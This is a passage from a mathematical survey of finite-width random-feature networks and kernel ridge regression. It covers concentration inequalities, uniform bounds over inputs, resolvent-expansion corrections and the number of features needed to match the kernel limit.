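Chebyshev's inequality bounds the failure probability by 1/(Nt²), so matching Bernstein's deviation bound of 0.055 would take over 300 million neurons. At a failure probability of 5% the bounds are much closer, 0.045 for Chebyshev and 0.028 for Bernstein. Tiny failure probabilities matter mainly when many quantities, such as the n² entries of a kernel matrix, must stay close to their means at once.

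If only some moments exist, Rosenthal's inequality is the general tool. For p ≥ 2, it bounds the p-th moment of the mean by

C_p [(v²/N)^(p/2) + N^(1−p) E|X|^p],

where v² is the variance and C_p depends only on p. The first part is what a normal variable would give, and the second is the contribution of single large terms. Markov's inequality then turns the moment into a probability. The fourth-moment row uses the exact version for p = 4, in which E X⁴ enters only after division by N³. For the degree-four features above, one can increase p with ln(1/δ) to get the best available bound.

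For terms in an interval of length r, Hoeffding's inequality gives the tail bound 2 exp(−2Nt²/r²). It doesn't require the variance, but it can be very loose when extreme values are rare. One example is the linear target with identity activation and w on the unit sphere, at an input x of length √d perpendicular to β. One neuron contributes d⟨β, w⟩⟨w, x⟩, which at d = 100 has a standard deviation of about 10 but ranges from −500 to 500. With N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at x by 27. The contribution is also (√(2d), √(2d))-sub-exponential, which follows from the normal case by averaging over the length of a Gaussian weight vector, and this gives a bound of 0.76.

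McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from sums to other functions of independent variables. If replacing wᵢ can change F(w₁, …, w_N) by at most cᵢ, then F exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σᵢ cᵢ²). This covers quantities such as ‖f_N − f_∞‖ that are not sums. If ‖α(w)σ(⟨w, ·⟩)‖ never exceeds B, replacing one neuron changes this norm by at most 2B/N. Since the mean of the norm is at most √(V/N), with probability at least 1 − δ

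‖f_N − f_∞‖ ≤ √(V/N) + B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

Bernstein's inequality also has a version for random elements of a Hilbert space, such as functions with the norm ‖·‖. Let ξᵢ = α(wᵢ)σ(⟨wᵢ, ·⟩) − f_∞ be the centred contribution of a neuron as a function of the input. If E‖ξᵢ‖^p ≤ ½ p! v² b^(p−2) for every p ≥ 2, then

P(‖f_N − f_∞‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−N t² / (2(v² + bt))).

This is the scalar inequality with norms in place of absolute values, and one can take v² = V if b is large enough. *Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2026) studies regression with outputs in a Hilbert space, such as functions. It imposes this growth condition on the outputs but requires bounded features, which excludes ReLU features with Gaussian weights. An operator version of the inequality plays the same role for the kernel as a whole.

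On the circle, V = 4 and ‖ξᵢ‖² = 1 + 6 cos² φᵢ, so the norm is at most √7. A bounded norm satisfies the growth condition with b equal to a third of the bound. At N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Hilbert-space inequality gives ‖f_N − f_∞‖² ≤ 0.012, whereas McDiarmid's inequality with B = √10 gives 0.035. For the target with the extra √2 cos 2θ, the scalar inequality bounds the first term of the risk difference by 0.078. Together, the bounds on the two terms put the risk within 0.09 of its limit with probability at least 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶. The average gap is 0.0004. Bounding the first term by 2‖f⋆ − f_∞‖ ‖f_N − f_∞‖ avoids a second calculation but gives the looser value 0.22.

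The last tool is for quadratic forms zᵀAz, where A is a fixed matrix and z has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates with mean zero. An example is the contribution of label noise to the error of a ridge fit, once one fixes the neurons and the training inputs. The Hanson–Wright inequality bounds the probability of a deviation t from the mean by

2 exp(−c min(t²/(K⁴‖A‖_F²), t/(K²‖A‖_op))),

where K bounds the ψ₂ norms of the coordinates, ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries, ‖A‖_op is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector and c is a universal constant. For standard normal z and symmetric A, the result follows from Jentzen and Kröger's lemmas. Rotating the coordinates turns zᵀAz into Σᵢ μᵢ gᵢ², with independent standard normal gᵢ and the eigenvalues μᵢ of A, and this sum is (2‖A‖_F, 4‖A‖_op)-sub-exponential. If A projects onto k directions, the mean is k and the standard deviation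 √(2k), a relative fluctuation of 14% at k = 100.

### From one input to all inputs

The inequalities for f_N(x) or K_N(x, x′) hold at inputs chosen before the neurons are drawn. The probability that a bound fails at some input can be much larger than at a given input. For finitely many inputs, a union bound limits this probability to the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If the activation lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 2,900 neurons are enough to estimate one kernel entry to within 0.1 with failure probability δ = 10⁻⁶. About 6,400 are enough for all 50 million distinct entries for 10,000 training inputs simultaneously, with the same accuracy and total failure probability.

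A sphere has infinitely many inputs, so a union bound needs a covering, which is a finite set of points such that every input lies close to one of them. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) uses such a covering for the kernel, with inputs on the sphere of radius √d, Gaussian weights and biases, and an activation with absolute value at most B and slope at most L. The proof has three steps.

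1. Balls of radius ρ cover the sphere, and at most (3√d/ρ)^d of them suffice. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all pairs of centres keep the kernel error below t/2 at the centres.
2. The largest slope of K_N − K over the sphere has mean at most 2LB. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds t/(4ρ) with probability at most 8ρLB/t.
3. If neither failure occurs, moving each of the two inputs from its nearest centre changes the kernel error by at most t/4. The error is then at most t everywhere.

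A larger ρ means fewer balls but more change between centres. With the best ρ, the width must be at least

(8B⁴(2d + 1)/t²) [ln((4d + 2)/δ) + (2d/(2d + 1)) ln(6LB/(t√d))].

For d = 100, B = L = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 3.5 million neurons, about 1,200 times as many as for a single pair, mainly because the logarithm of the number of balls is proportional to d. At a given width, the guaranteed error therefore grows by a factor of order √d, up to logarithms.

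The required number of neurons is this large partly because Markov's inequality, used in the second step of the proof, makes the factor 2d + 1 multiply ln(1/δ). If the weight vectors have length one and there are no biases, the slope of K_N − K is always at most 2LB, so the bound in that step holds with certainty. The dimension then multiplies only the logarithm from the covering, and 1.3 million neurons are enough. The reduction is larger if the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, because the rotational symmetry of Gaussian weights lets Tansley and colleagues replace d by the subspace's dimension. With dimension 5, their formula gives about 175,000 neurons.

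Another method avoids the covering. Yehudai and Shamir consider inputs and weight vectors of length at most one, an activation with slope at most L and |σ(0)| ≤ L, and output weights from a formula with |α(w)| ≤ C. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup_x |f_N(x) − f_∞(x)| ≤ (LC/√N)(4 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

McDiarmid's inequality controls how far the largest error deviates from its mean. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the features can line up with random signs, gives a bound on that mean. Averaging N vectors of length at most one, each multiplied by a random sign, gives a vector whose typical length is at most 1/√N in any dimension.

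The bound does not contain d explicitly, but C can depend on d and make the bound large. For a linear target with identity activation at d = 100, C is 300, and the bound is 28 at N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The target never exceeds 1 on these inputs, and the largest error is typically about 0.1. Like Daniely's variance bound, this bound is loose because it uses a largest value instead of a mean square. Inputs of length √d instead of 1 would add another factor of √d.

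Bounding the population risk requires neither method, because the risk averages over inputs and so depends only on ‖f_N − f_∞‖ and the inner product in the first term. Uniform bounds are for guarantees at the worst input, or at inputs that someone chooses after seeing the neurons. The second case includes the setting of Tansley and colleagues, where an attacker searches for training inputs that explain the trained weights.

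### Common errors

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded terms, so it doesn't apply directly to ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights, whose outputs are unbounded. A common fix is to clip the features at a level that all N of them stay below with high probability, but this gives a loose bound. Let ⟨w, x⟩ be standard normal, N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The largest ⟨wᵢ, x⟩² is then below 2 ln(2N/δ) = 47 except with probability δ. For squared outputs between 0 and 47, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about 1.3 for K_N(x, x), whose true value is 0.5. The sub-exponential bound with v = 2 and b = 4 gives 0.11 without clipping.

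*LUNA* (2025), which proposes a faster attention mechanism for transformers with learned kernel features, does separate the two cases, using a Gaussian bound for bounded features and a Bernstein bound for ReLU. The Bernstein bound is flawed in a different way, because it measures each feature by how steeply it varies with the weights and leaves out the feature's mean. For example, the product of a constant feature A and a standard normal feature has standard deviation A, but the bound would imply that the product never varies, because the constant has slope zero. The correct bound uses the features' ψ₂ norms without subtracting their means. The paper also claims an approximation that holds for all pairs of inputs at once, but its sampling bounds apply to one pair at a time, and extending them to all pairs would require a covering argument.

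ψ₁ norms that grow with d are also easily mistaken for constants. The contribution d⟨β, w⟩⟨w, x⟩ has a ψ₁ norm of order √d at an input of length √d perpendicular to β. Keeping the error at that input below a fixed level therefore takes a width proportional to d, even though the dimension does not appear explicitly in Bernstein's inequality. In *LUNA*, the weights are standard normal in every coordinate, so a feature's slope grows with the length of the input. For inputs of length √d, the ψ₁ bound on a kernel entry is of order d.

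The most serious error is to keep using these inequalities after fitting the output weights. Let X₁, …, X_N be independent standard normal variables. If the signs sᵢ = ±1 do not depend on them, the average (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢXᵢ stays below 0.054 at N = 10,000, except with probability 10⁻⁶. If each sᵢ instead matches the sign of Xᵢ, the terms no longer have mean zero, and the average is close to E|X| = 0.80 at every width. Fitting has a similar effect because each output weight then depends on all the neurons.

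A uniform bound still applies after fitting because it holds for every choice at once. Tansley and colleagues apply their kernel bound this way to coefficients computed from the same features. If the kernel error is at most t at every pair of inputs, replacing K_N by K changes the squared norm of Σᵢ cᵢ K_N(xᵢ, ·) in the kernel's function space by at most t (Σᵢ |cᵢ|)². The width needed to guarantee a fixed accuracy therefore grows like the fourth power of Σᵢ |cᵢ|. Because the coefficients also depend on the drawn neurons, this width condition is useful only with a separate bound on the size of the coefficients.

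## The correction when the output weights are fitted to a fixed sample

Once its output weights are fitted, a network is no longer an average of independent terms. The kernel values that determine the fit are still averages of this kind, so one can first describe the random kernel and then use the formula for the fit to calculate how the kernel's fluctuations affect the network.

The n training inputs and their labels y are fixed. K_N denotes the matrix K_N(X, X), G its average over the neurons, and Δ = K_N − G the fluctuation. In a two-layer network, G is the limiting kernel matrix K(X, X). The fit involves the inverse of K_N + λI, and the average of an inverse differs from the inverse of the average, so the average risk differs from the risk at the average kernel.

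### A single training point

The circle example shows the effect with n = 1. The training input is at θ = 0, its label is √2 (the value of the target √2 cos θ there), and λ = 0.5. K_N is a single number, the average of N squared neuron outputs, with mean 2.5 and variance 14.625/N. The squared training error is 2λ²/(K_N + λ)².

This is a convex function of K_N, so by Jensen's inequality its average exceeds 0.0556, its value at the mean kernel. Expanding the function around the mean gives the size of the excess. The linear term averages to zero, and the quadratic term raises the average training error by a fraction 3 Var(K_N)/(2.5 + λ)² = 4.9/N, or 4.9% at N = 100.

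### The resolvent expansion

For larger n, let S_N = (K_N + λI)⁻¹ and S = (G + λI)⁻¹. Such inverses are called resolvents. Multiplying out confirms that S_N = S − SΔS_N. Substituting this expression for the S_N on its own right-hand side, and then doing so once more, gives the finite resolvent identity

S_N = S − SΔS + SΔSΔS − SΔSΔSΔS_N.

The identity is exact for every draw of the neurons. Repeating the substitution forever would give an infinite series that converges only when Δ is small enough. Stopping after three steps avoids that condition. The last term contains everything beyond second order, and its factor S_N has norm at most 1/λ because K_N has no negative eigenvalues.

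Kim, who writes γ for the penalty called λ here, applies the identity to the training error. The residuals of a ridge fit are λS_N y, so the training error is (λ²/n) yᵀS_N² y. Squaring the identity produces S², two terms linear in Δ, three quadratic terms and a remainder. The linear terms, −S²ΔS and −SΔS², average to zero because Δ does. The quadratic terms average to

L = S² E[ΔSΔ] S + S E[ΔS²Δ] S + S E[ΔSΔ] S².

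Let φᵢ be the vector of neuron i's outputs at the n training inputs. Then Δ is the mean of the N independent matrices φᵢφᵢᵀ − G, so each expectation in L is of order 1/N for the same reason as the gap V/N for formula weights. The average training error is therefore

(λ²/n) yᵀ(S² + L) y + remainder.

With δ for ‖Δ‖_op, also called the spectral norm of Δ, Kim bounds the remainder by

(λ²‖y‖²/n) E[4δ³/λ⁵ + 3δ⁴/λ⁶ + 2δ⁵/λ⁷ + δ⁶/λ⁸].

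For a fixed sample, δ is of order N^(−1/2), so the remainder is O(N^(−3/2)) if the moments of δ up to the sixth shrink at the matching rates. For independent neurons the remainder is O(N^(−2)), because the cubic term is an average over N³ triples of neurons and only the N triples that repeat one neuron three times contribute to its expectation. A bound in terms of norms doesn't capture this cancellation. The high powers of 1/λ in the bound are a more serious limitation, and the constants also depend on n, so the result doesn't cover a penalty that tends to zero or a sample that grows with the width.

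### What the test error needs in addition

The prediction at a new input also uses k_N(x), the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Let A_N = E_x[k_N(x) k_N(x)ᵀ] and b_N = E_x[f⋆(x) k_N(x)]. The excess risk is

yᵀS_N A_N S_N y − 2 b_Nᵀ S_N y + E_x[f⋆(x)²].

Kim's baseline replaces K_N, A_N and b_N by their means. In a two-layer network, this baseline includes part of the finite-width gap because the mean of A_N includes the variance of k_N(x). The baseline is the average risk of a network whose output weights come from the formula α(w) = Σⱼ cⱼ σ(⟨w, xⱼ⟩), with the coefficients c = Sy fixed from the kernel limit. The infinite-width limit of that network is kernel ridge regression, so the baseline equals R(n, ∞) + V/N, with V computed for this α. The rest of the 1/N gap comes from refitting the weights to each draw.

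Some terms of the refitting correction contain only averages such as E[ΔSΔ], as for the training error. Others contain covariances between Δ and the fluctuations of A_N and b_N. These mixed train-test covariances measure whether a draw that increases the kernel among training points also increases it between training and test points. If it does, the two effects partly cancel in the prediction.

On the circle with one training point, the kernel limit has an excess risk of 0.694. The formula part V/N adds 1.03/N and refitting subtracts 0.44/N, so the average gap is 0.58/N to first order. The refitting correction combines +0.68/N from fluctuations of K_N alone with −1.12/N from the mixed covariances, so leaving out the mixed covariances would give it the wrong sign.

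No statistic of the training inputs can replace them. Kim proves this with two feature maps that agree at every training input but differ at one further input x⋆. In the first map, every neuron outputs zero at x⋆. In the second, every neuron repeats its output at the first training input. The two maps have the same training kernel in every draw and, with the same labels, the same training error. If x⋆ has positive probability under the test distribution, their test corrections and train-test gaps generally differ.

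### Tests of the expansion

Kim's experiments use 32 one-dimensional training points drawn from a standard normal distribution and 1,024 test points. The target functions are sin(2x), a cubic polynomial and |x|. The features come from frozen tanh or ReLU networks with one to five hidden layers. The networks have seven widths, from 256 to 2,048, and each setting uses 6,000 feature draws. The main comparisons use λ = 0.1.

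The correction formula contains an explicit factor 1/N, so a correction that shrinks like 1/N confirms very little. Kim therefore also measures the kernel fluctuation Δ directly. The average of N times the sum of squared entries of Δ barely changes with width, with fitted exponents between −0.017 and −0.006.

The more informative test measures the discrepancy between the average error and its prediction, before and after adding the correction. The error varies between draws by far more than this discrepancy, so Kim reduces the noise by subtracting from each draw its own linear and quadratic terms, which leaves the mean of the remainder unchanged. Before the correction, the discrepancy falls as a power of the width N, with fitted exponents between −1.018 and −1.013 for penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Afterwards, the exponents range from −2.55 to −1.59. These rule out a leftover 1/N term but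 can't distinguish N^(−3/2) from N^(−2), because the remaining discrepancy is close to the sampling noise.

The correction reduces the discrepancy in all 126 comparisons at λ = 0.1, which cover six combinations of target and architecture, seven widths and three quantities (training error, test error and their difference). The ratio of the discrepancy's lower confidence limit before the correction to its upper limit afterwards is at least 10.7, with a median of 72. In 95 of the comparisons, the confidence interval for the remaining discrepancy includes zero.

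Kim also tests the correction without the mixed covariances. The experiment keeps the training points and feature draws but evaluates the test error under three normal distributions of inputs: the original, one shifted by 1 and one with twice the standard deviation. The training correction is identical in all three. With only the training-kernel covariance, the correction moves the predicted test error in the wrong direction each time and leaves a discrepancy 2.6 to 4.1 times as large as with no correction. The full correction removes the discrepancy. The one-point calculation on the circle shows the same pattern, with a factor of 2.5.

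These tests use one-dimensional inputs and one training sample per setting, so they can't show how accuracy varies between samples or in high dimensions. The correction also predicts only the average error, not how far a single network's error is from it.

### Why width alone does not decide accuracy

Each further term of the expansion contains one more factor SΔ. Kim's diagnostic for the second-order truncation is the size of that factor,

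q = ‖(G + λI)⁻¹Δ‖,

in spectral norm. When q is well below one, each term tends to be much smaller than the one before. When q is near one or above, the terms left out can matter as much as those kept, although the identity remains exact.

The dependence on λ is easiest to see for Gaussian features, in the eigenvector basis of G. Let ρ₁, ρ₂, … be the eigenvalues of G in decreasing order. The entry of Δ that links different directions i and j has standard deviation √(ρᵢρⱼ/N), and multiplying by S divides it by ρᵢ + λ. The ratio √ρᵢ/(ρᵢ + λ) is largest when ρᵢ = λ, and the entry linking such a direction to the top one then has standard deviation √(ρ₁/(4λN)). For ρ₁ = 20 and N = 1,000, this is 0.22 at λ = 0.1 but 2.2 at λ = 0.001. If the kernel has eigenvalues near the penalty, reducing the penalty a hundredfold requires a hundred times the width to keep q the same.

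Kim measured q at four widths from 256 to 2,048 and seven penalties from 0.001 to 1. At the smallest penalty, q exceeded one in every draw at some widths, and at the largest penalty it never did. The rank correlation between the average q and the relative error left after the correction was 0.82 for the training error and 0.95 for the test error. For the target |x| with ReLU features, the median relative error left in the test prediction was 8.3% at λ = 0.005 and below 0.004% at λ = 0.5. A network of moderate width can therefore be well within the expansion's range while a wider one with a weaker penalty is outside it.

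Computing q requires only the training inputs and repeated draws of the neurons, not the labels. Because the target and the architecture also affect the error, q is a diagnostic rather than a bound.

The effect of sample size also depends on the penalty λ. In a fit across four sample sizes n, the training-error correction shrank like n^(−0.66) at λ = 0.01 but grew like n^(0.41) at λ = 0.2, while its exponent in the width N stayed near −1 in both cases. We therefore can't extrapolate from a single power law in n and N.

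### Finite width as a larger ridge penalty

The expansion describes small departures from the kernel limit. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, found a description that also covers widths comparable to the sample size. They take each feature to be an independent draw of a Gaussian process with covariance K and keep the training sample fixed. The predictor averaged over features is then close to kernel ridge regression with a larger penalty λ̃, the effective ridge, which solves

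λ̃ = λ + (λ̃/N) Σᵢ ρᵢ/(ρᵢ + λ̃),

where the sum runs over the n eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The sum is the effective dimension at penalty λ̃, a count of the kernel directions that the penalty leaves active. A direction with ρᵢ far above λ̃ counts as nearly one, and a direction far below it as nearly zero.

The second-order expansion gives the same answer when the effect is small. For Gaussian features,

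E[ΔSΔ] = (1/N)(tr(GS) G + GSG),

and tr(GS) is the effective dimension at λ. Inserting this into the average residual λE[S_N]y produces two corrections. The one with the trace is exactly what one gets, to first order, by raising the penalty from λ to λ(1 + tr(GS)/N). The other lacks the factor tr(GS), so it is comparatively small when many directions are active.

Jacot and colleagues prove that the effective ridge always decreases towards λ as the width N grows and, for N > n, never exceeds λN/(N − n). If all eigenvalues equal 1 and λ = 0.1, for example, it is 0.101 at N = 100n, 0.110 at N = 10n, 0.174 at N = 2n and 1.18 at N = n/2. As λ goes to zero, the effective ridge also goes to zero when N > n. When N < n, it tends to a positive value at which the effective dimension equals N, so a narrow network is regularised even without an explicit penalty.

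By the same equation, one can compensate by fitting the network with a smaller penalty. Setting λ = λ⋆(1 − D/N), where D is the effective dimension at λ⋆, imitates kernel ridge regression with penalty λ⋆. In the example with equal eigenvalues, an effective ridge of λ⋆ = 0.1 at N = 2n requires λ = 0.055.

At each input x, the average predictor differs from kernel ridge regression at λ̃ by at most

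c √K(x, x) √(yᵀG⁻¹y) / N,

where c depends on λ, the ratio N/n and the average of K(x, x) over the sample. The variance of the predictor between draws is also of order 1/N, with yᵀG⁻¹y in place of its square root. If N and n grow in a fixed ratio and yᵀG⁻¹y stays bounded, the average risk therefore approaches the risk of kernel ridge regression at λ̃. It need not approach the risk at the original λ, because λ̃ doesn't approach λ at a fixed ratio.

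If the labels are noiseless and the target lies in the kernel's function space, yᵀG⁻¹y is at most the target's squared norm. Label noise of variance τ² adds τ² tr(G⁻¹) on average, which is at least τ²n divided by the average of K(x, x). With noisy labels, the variance bound is therefore at least of order n/N and no longer vanishes when width and sample size grow in proportion.

Jacot and colleagues checked the equivalence on 100 images of the handwritten digits 7 and 9. The test error of the averaged predictor agreed almost perfectly with that of kernel ridge regression at λ̃, even at small widths. A single network has additional error from its own draw of features, which the larger penalty doesn't account for. In the limit of zero penalty with N ≥ n, the average predictor equals the kernel predictor exactly, so the variance from the draw of features is the entire gap. The average gap therefore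 can't be negative, and it can be very large when N is close to n.

### Width relative to sample size

Each entry of K_N has an error of order N^(−1/2) whatever the sample size, but inverting the matrix involves all n² entries. Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices*, show that for nearly orthogonal inputs and a centred activation, the spectral norm of K_N − G is of order √(n/N). The eigenvalues of K_N − G, divided by √(n/N), have a non-trivial limiting distribution as n and N/n grow, so √(n/N) is the true order of the fluctuation. If N is only proportional to n, K_N doesn't concentrate around its mean in spectral norm.

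Small errors in the entries of K_N can produce large errors in its eigenvalues. With Gaussian features and G = I, every eigenvalue of G is 1, but for large n and N ≥ n the eigenvalues of K_N fill the interval from (1 − √(n/N))² to (1 + √(n/N))². At N = 100n the interval runs from 0.81 to 1.21. At N = n = 10,000 it runs from 0 to 4, even though a typical entry of K_N differs from the corresponding entry of G by only about 0.01.

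*Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) uses this kind of concentration to bound the errors of a single network. The inputs are fixed unit vectors. They are nearly orthogonal if, for some degree ℓ, raising every inner product between them to the power ℓ + 1 gives a matrix whose summed squared differences from the identity tend to zero as n grows. For 500 random points on the sphere in 500 dimensions, the square root of this sum is about 1.7 with squared inner products and 0.17 with cubed ones, so ℓ = 2 is the appropriate degree.

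The activation must also have a component of degree above ℓ. This component's outputs at different inputs are almost uncorrelated, so it adds a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero. This acts like a built-in ridge penalty, so the results cover λ = 0, where Kim's bound is infinite.

The main step of the proof shows that the normalised fluctuation S^(1/2)ΔS^(1/2) has norm at most of order √(n/N), up to powers of log N, with probability at least 1 − N^(−2). The proof clips the activation at a level that no neuron is likely to reach and applies the matrix version of Bernstein's inequality. The factor n enters because each neuron contributes a matrix φφᵀ/N, whose norm is of order n/N. The normalised fluctuation has the same eigenvalues as SΔ, so its norm never exceeds q. The norm can be much smaller than q, because q also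 depends on how far apart the eigenvalues of G are.

When N exceeds n by a large enough power of log N, the training error of the network differs from that of kernel ridge regression with the same λ by at most a constant times

λ² ‖y‖² / √(nN),

again up to powers of log N. With labels of order one this is λ²√(n/N). For the test error, the bound is of order (1 + λ)√(n/N). It covers targets of the form τ(⟨β, x⟩) with a random Gaussian direction β, and averages the risk over that direction, the label noise and the test input. The test inputs must be nearly orthogonal to the training inputs as well.

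These rates are slower than Kim's 1/N because they apply to a single draw, for which the linear term in Δ doesn't cancel. In Wang and Zhu's simulations, which used random points on a sphere and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the differences in training and test error fell roughly like N^(−1/2) or faster. The bounds guarantee closeness only when N is much larger than n. Showing that fewer features suffice requires other arguments, based on a sample drawn at random from a distribution.

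The ratio n/N also appears before any fitting. If the output weights are random as well as the first layer, the network's outputs at n fixed inputs approach a Gaussian vector as the width grows. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, bound the distance between the two by

D√(n/N),

where D depends on neither the width nor the particular set of inputs. The distance is the quadratic Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square difference that one can achieve by generating the two random vectors together.

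The bound requires the smallest positive eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to grow in proportion to n. Wiederhold and colleagues verify this condition for polynomial activations on regular grids. The condition fails for any kernel whose matrix rank grows without bound as the number of inputs increases, so the bound does not apply to strictly positive definite kernels.

Their bound is informative about the whole output vector only if N is much larger than n. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that a narrower network is far from Gaussian. The vector's length is of order √n, so the root-mean-square error per input is at most D/√N, which doesn't depend on n. Wiederhold and colleagues use this per-input bound to make the grid arbitrarily fine, and obtain an N^(−1/2) bound on the largest error over a box of inputs. For an activation of degree r in d dimensions, the constant in that bound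 contains the factor (r + 1)^d, which is 59,049 for a quadratic activation in ten dimensions.

If the error at each input is small, the infinite-width limit approximates the outputs of an untrained network well, but it may not approximate a ridge fit with a weak penalty. In the Gaussian example with N = n, every kernel entry is accurate to about 1%, yet some eigenvalues of K_N are close to zero. The inverse in the ridge fit therefore amplifies the labels' components along the corresponding eigenvectors far more than it would with the limiting kernel.

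## How many features are enough to match the kernel limit

The bounds for a fixed sample guarantee that a network is close to the kernel predictor only when N is much larger than n. Matching the kernel's excess risk is a weaker requirement. If kernel ridge regression has an excess risk of order n^(−1/2), the network can add an error of the same order and still learn at the same rate. The width needed is therefore the smallest at which the error from using finitely many features is no larger than the kernel method's own error.

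### Three sources of error

Let L be the operator that averages a function against the limiting kernel, (Lg)(x) = E_x′[K(x, x′) g(x′)]. L multiplies each eigenfunction ψₖ by its eigenvalue ξₖ². Let L_N be the same operator with K_N in place of K. The ridge penalty λ is weighed against a sum over n samples, so we compare eigenvalues with the penalty per sample, κ = λ/n.

With unlimited data and penalty κ, kernel regression would return L(L + κ)⁻¹f⋆ and the network would return L_N(L_N + κ)⁻¹f⋆. The error of the fitted network therefore splits into three parts:

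f̂_N − f⋆ = [f̂_N − L_N(L_N + κ)⁻¹f⋆] + [L_N(L_N + κ)⁻¹f⋆ − L(L + κ)⁻¹f⋆] + [L(L + κ)⁻¹f⋆ − f⋆].

*Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2018) bounds the excess risk in terms of the sampling error, the feature-approximation error and the regularisation bias.

If the target lies in the kernel's function space, with squared norm M = Σₖ βₖ²/ξₖ², the squared bias is at most κM/4. Label noise contributes a sampling error with mean square of order τ²D/n, where D = Σₖ ξₖ²/(ξₖ² + κ) is the effective dimension at κ. A larger κ increases the bias but reduces the error from label noise.

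The middle bracket equals κ(L_N + κ)⁻¹(L_N − L)(L + κ)⁻¹f⋆. Its size depends on the regularised difference between the two operators,

A = (L + κ)^(−1/2) (L_N − L) (L + κ)^(−1/2).

If ‖A‖ ≤ ½, the mean square of the bracket is at most κM/2, which is the same order as the bound on the bias. A fixed relative accuracy is therefore enough, and ‖A‖ doesn't have to shrink as n grows. Directions with eigenvalues far below κ also need little accuracy, because the penalty suppresses them.

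### Operator Bernstein and leverage

A is an average of N independent random operators, so bounding its norm calls for an operator version of Bernstein's inequality. Minsker (2011), in *On Some Extensions of Bernstein's Inequality for Self-Adjoint Operators*, proves one that suits infinite-dimensional problems. Let X₁, …, X_N be independent self-adjoint matrices with mean zero and norm at most U. Let S = Σᵢ E Xᵢ² and v² ≥ ‖S‖. For t² ≥ v² + Ut/3, the proof gives

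P(‖Σᵢ Xᵢ‖ > t) ≤ 14 (tr S/v²) exp(−t²/(2(v² + Ut/3))).

The exponential factor is the same as in the scalar inequality. When v² = ‖S‖, the factor in front of it contains the trace of S divided by its norm. Minsker calls this ratio the effective rank, and *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) calls it the intrinsic dimension. It counts the directions that carry a substantial share of the variance. The ordinary matrix inequality uses the size of the matrix instead of this ratio, and that size would be infinite for operators on functions.

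To apply the inequality to A, one needs the regularised size of a single feature, called its leverage:

ℓ(w) = ‖(L + κ)^(−1/2) σ(⟨w, ·⟩)‖² = Σₖ ξₖ² φₖ(w)²/(ξₖ² + κ).

The average of ℓ(w) over the neurons is the effective dimension D. Let F be its largest value. Each of the N terms in A has norm at most F/N, one can take v² = F/N, and the trace of S is at most FD/N. Hence

P(‖A‖ > t) ≤ 14 D exp(−N t²/(2F(1 + t/3))).

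Setting t = ½ shows that N ≥ (28/3) F ln(14D/δ) features are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. This threshold is proportional to the largest leverage, F, but grows only logarithmically with the effective dimension, D. *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions* (Ming and Yu, 2026) uses a threshold of 3F max{ln(14D/δ), 1}, which corresponds to ‖A‖ ≤ 0.94. It requires fewer features but leaves a larger constant in the error.

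In the circle example, every neuron has the same leverage by symmetry, so F = D. Since the kernel has five eigenfunctions, D is below 5 for every κ. About 410 neurons therefore suffice at every sample size, with probability 99%.

For other kernels, F usually grows as κ shrinks, but it is at most B²/κ, where B² is an upper bound on the mean square of any neuron's output. For the ReLU neurons in the linear-target example, B² = ½ in any dimension.

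### From n features to √n

For losses that change at most in proportion to the change in the prediction, Rahimi and Recht's 2008 result bounds the excess risk by a multiple of R/√n + R/√N, where R is the largest allowed value of |α(w)|. An error of order n^(−1/2) therefore takes about n features, which saves no computing time. The bound doesn't show that √n features are enough, although Li, Liu and Zhang (2022) attribute that result to the 2008 paper in *Ridgeless Regression with Random Features*.

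Rudi and Rosasco reduced the number to about √n log n for the squared loss. They set κ = n^(−1/2), which means λ = √n. The bias is then of order n^(−1/2), and so is the noise term, because D ≤ F ≤ B²√n. The same bound on F, inserted into the operator inequality, gives the number of features. Their theorem states that for large enough n,

N = c₀ √n ln(108B²√n/δ)

features give an excess risk of at most c₁ ln²(18/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. Here B bounds the features themselves, and the theorem also assumes bounded labels and a target in the kernel's function space. No method can improve on the n^(−1/2) rate without further assumptions. Computing time falls from order n³ for exact kernel ridge regression to about n², and memory from n² to about n^(3/2).

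The theorem shows only that the network's risk has the same rate as the kernel's, so at this width it can still be several times as large. In the bound, the root-mean-square feature error is proportional to ‖A‖, which shrinks like √(F/N), so halving the error takes about four times as many features.

Lanthaler and Nelsen (2023), in *Error Bounds for Learning with Vector-Valued Random Features*, removed the logarithm of n. They require N ≥ ln(32/δ)/κ and n ≥ ln(16/δ)/κ², and bound the excess risk by a constant times κ. Setting κ of order n^(−1/2) gives about √n features. Their proof works with the risk directly, as Rahimi and Recht's did, and needs no matrix concentration. Using √n features can be enough because the formula weights have an average gap of V/N, which is of order n^(−1/2) at N = √n, and the ridge fit's penalised training error is no larger than theirs.

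An example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose each neuron outputs a single eigenfunction, √T ψₖ with probability ξₖ²/T, where T is the sum of the eigenvalues. The average product of outputs is then K, as required. N draws miss direction k with probability at most exp(−Nξₖ²/T), so the expected part of the target that no neuron can fit is at most

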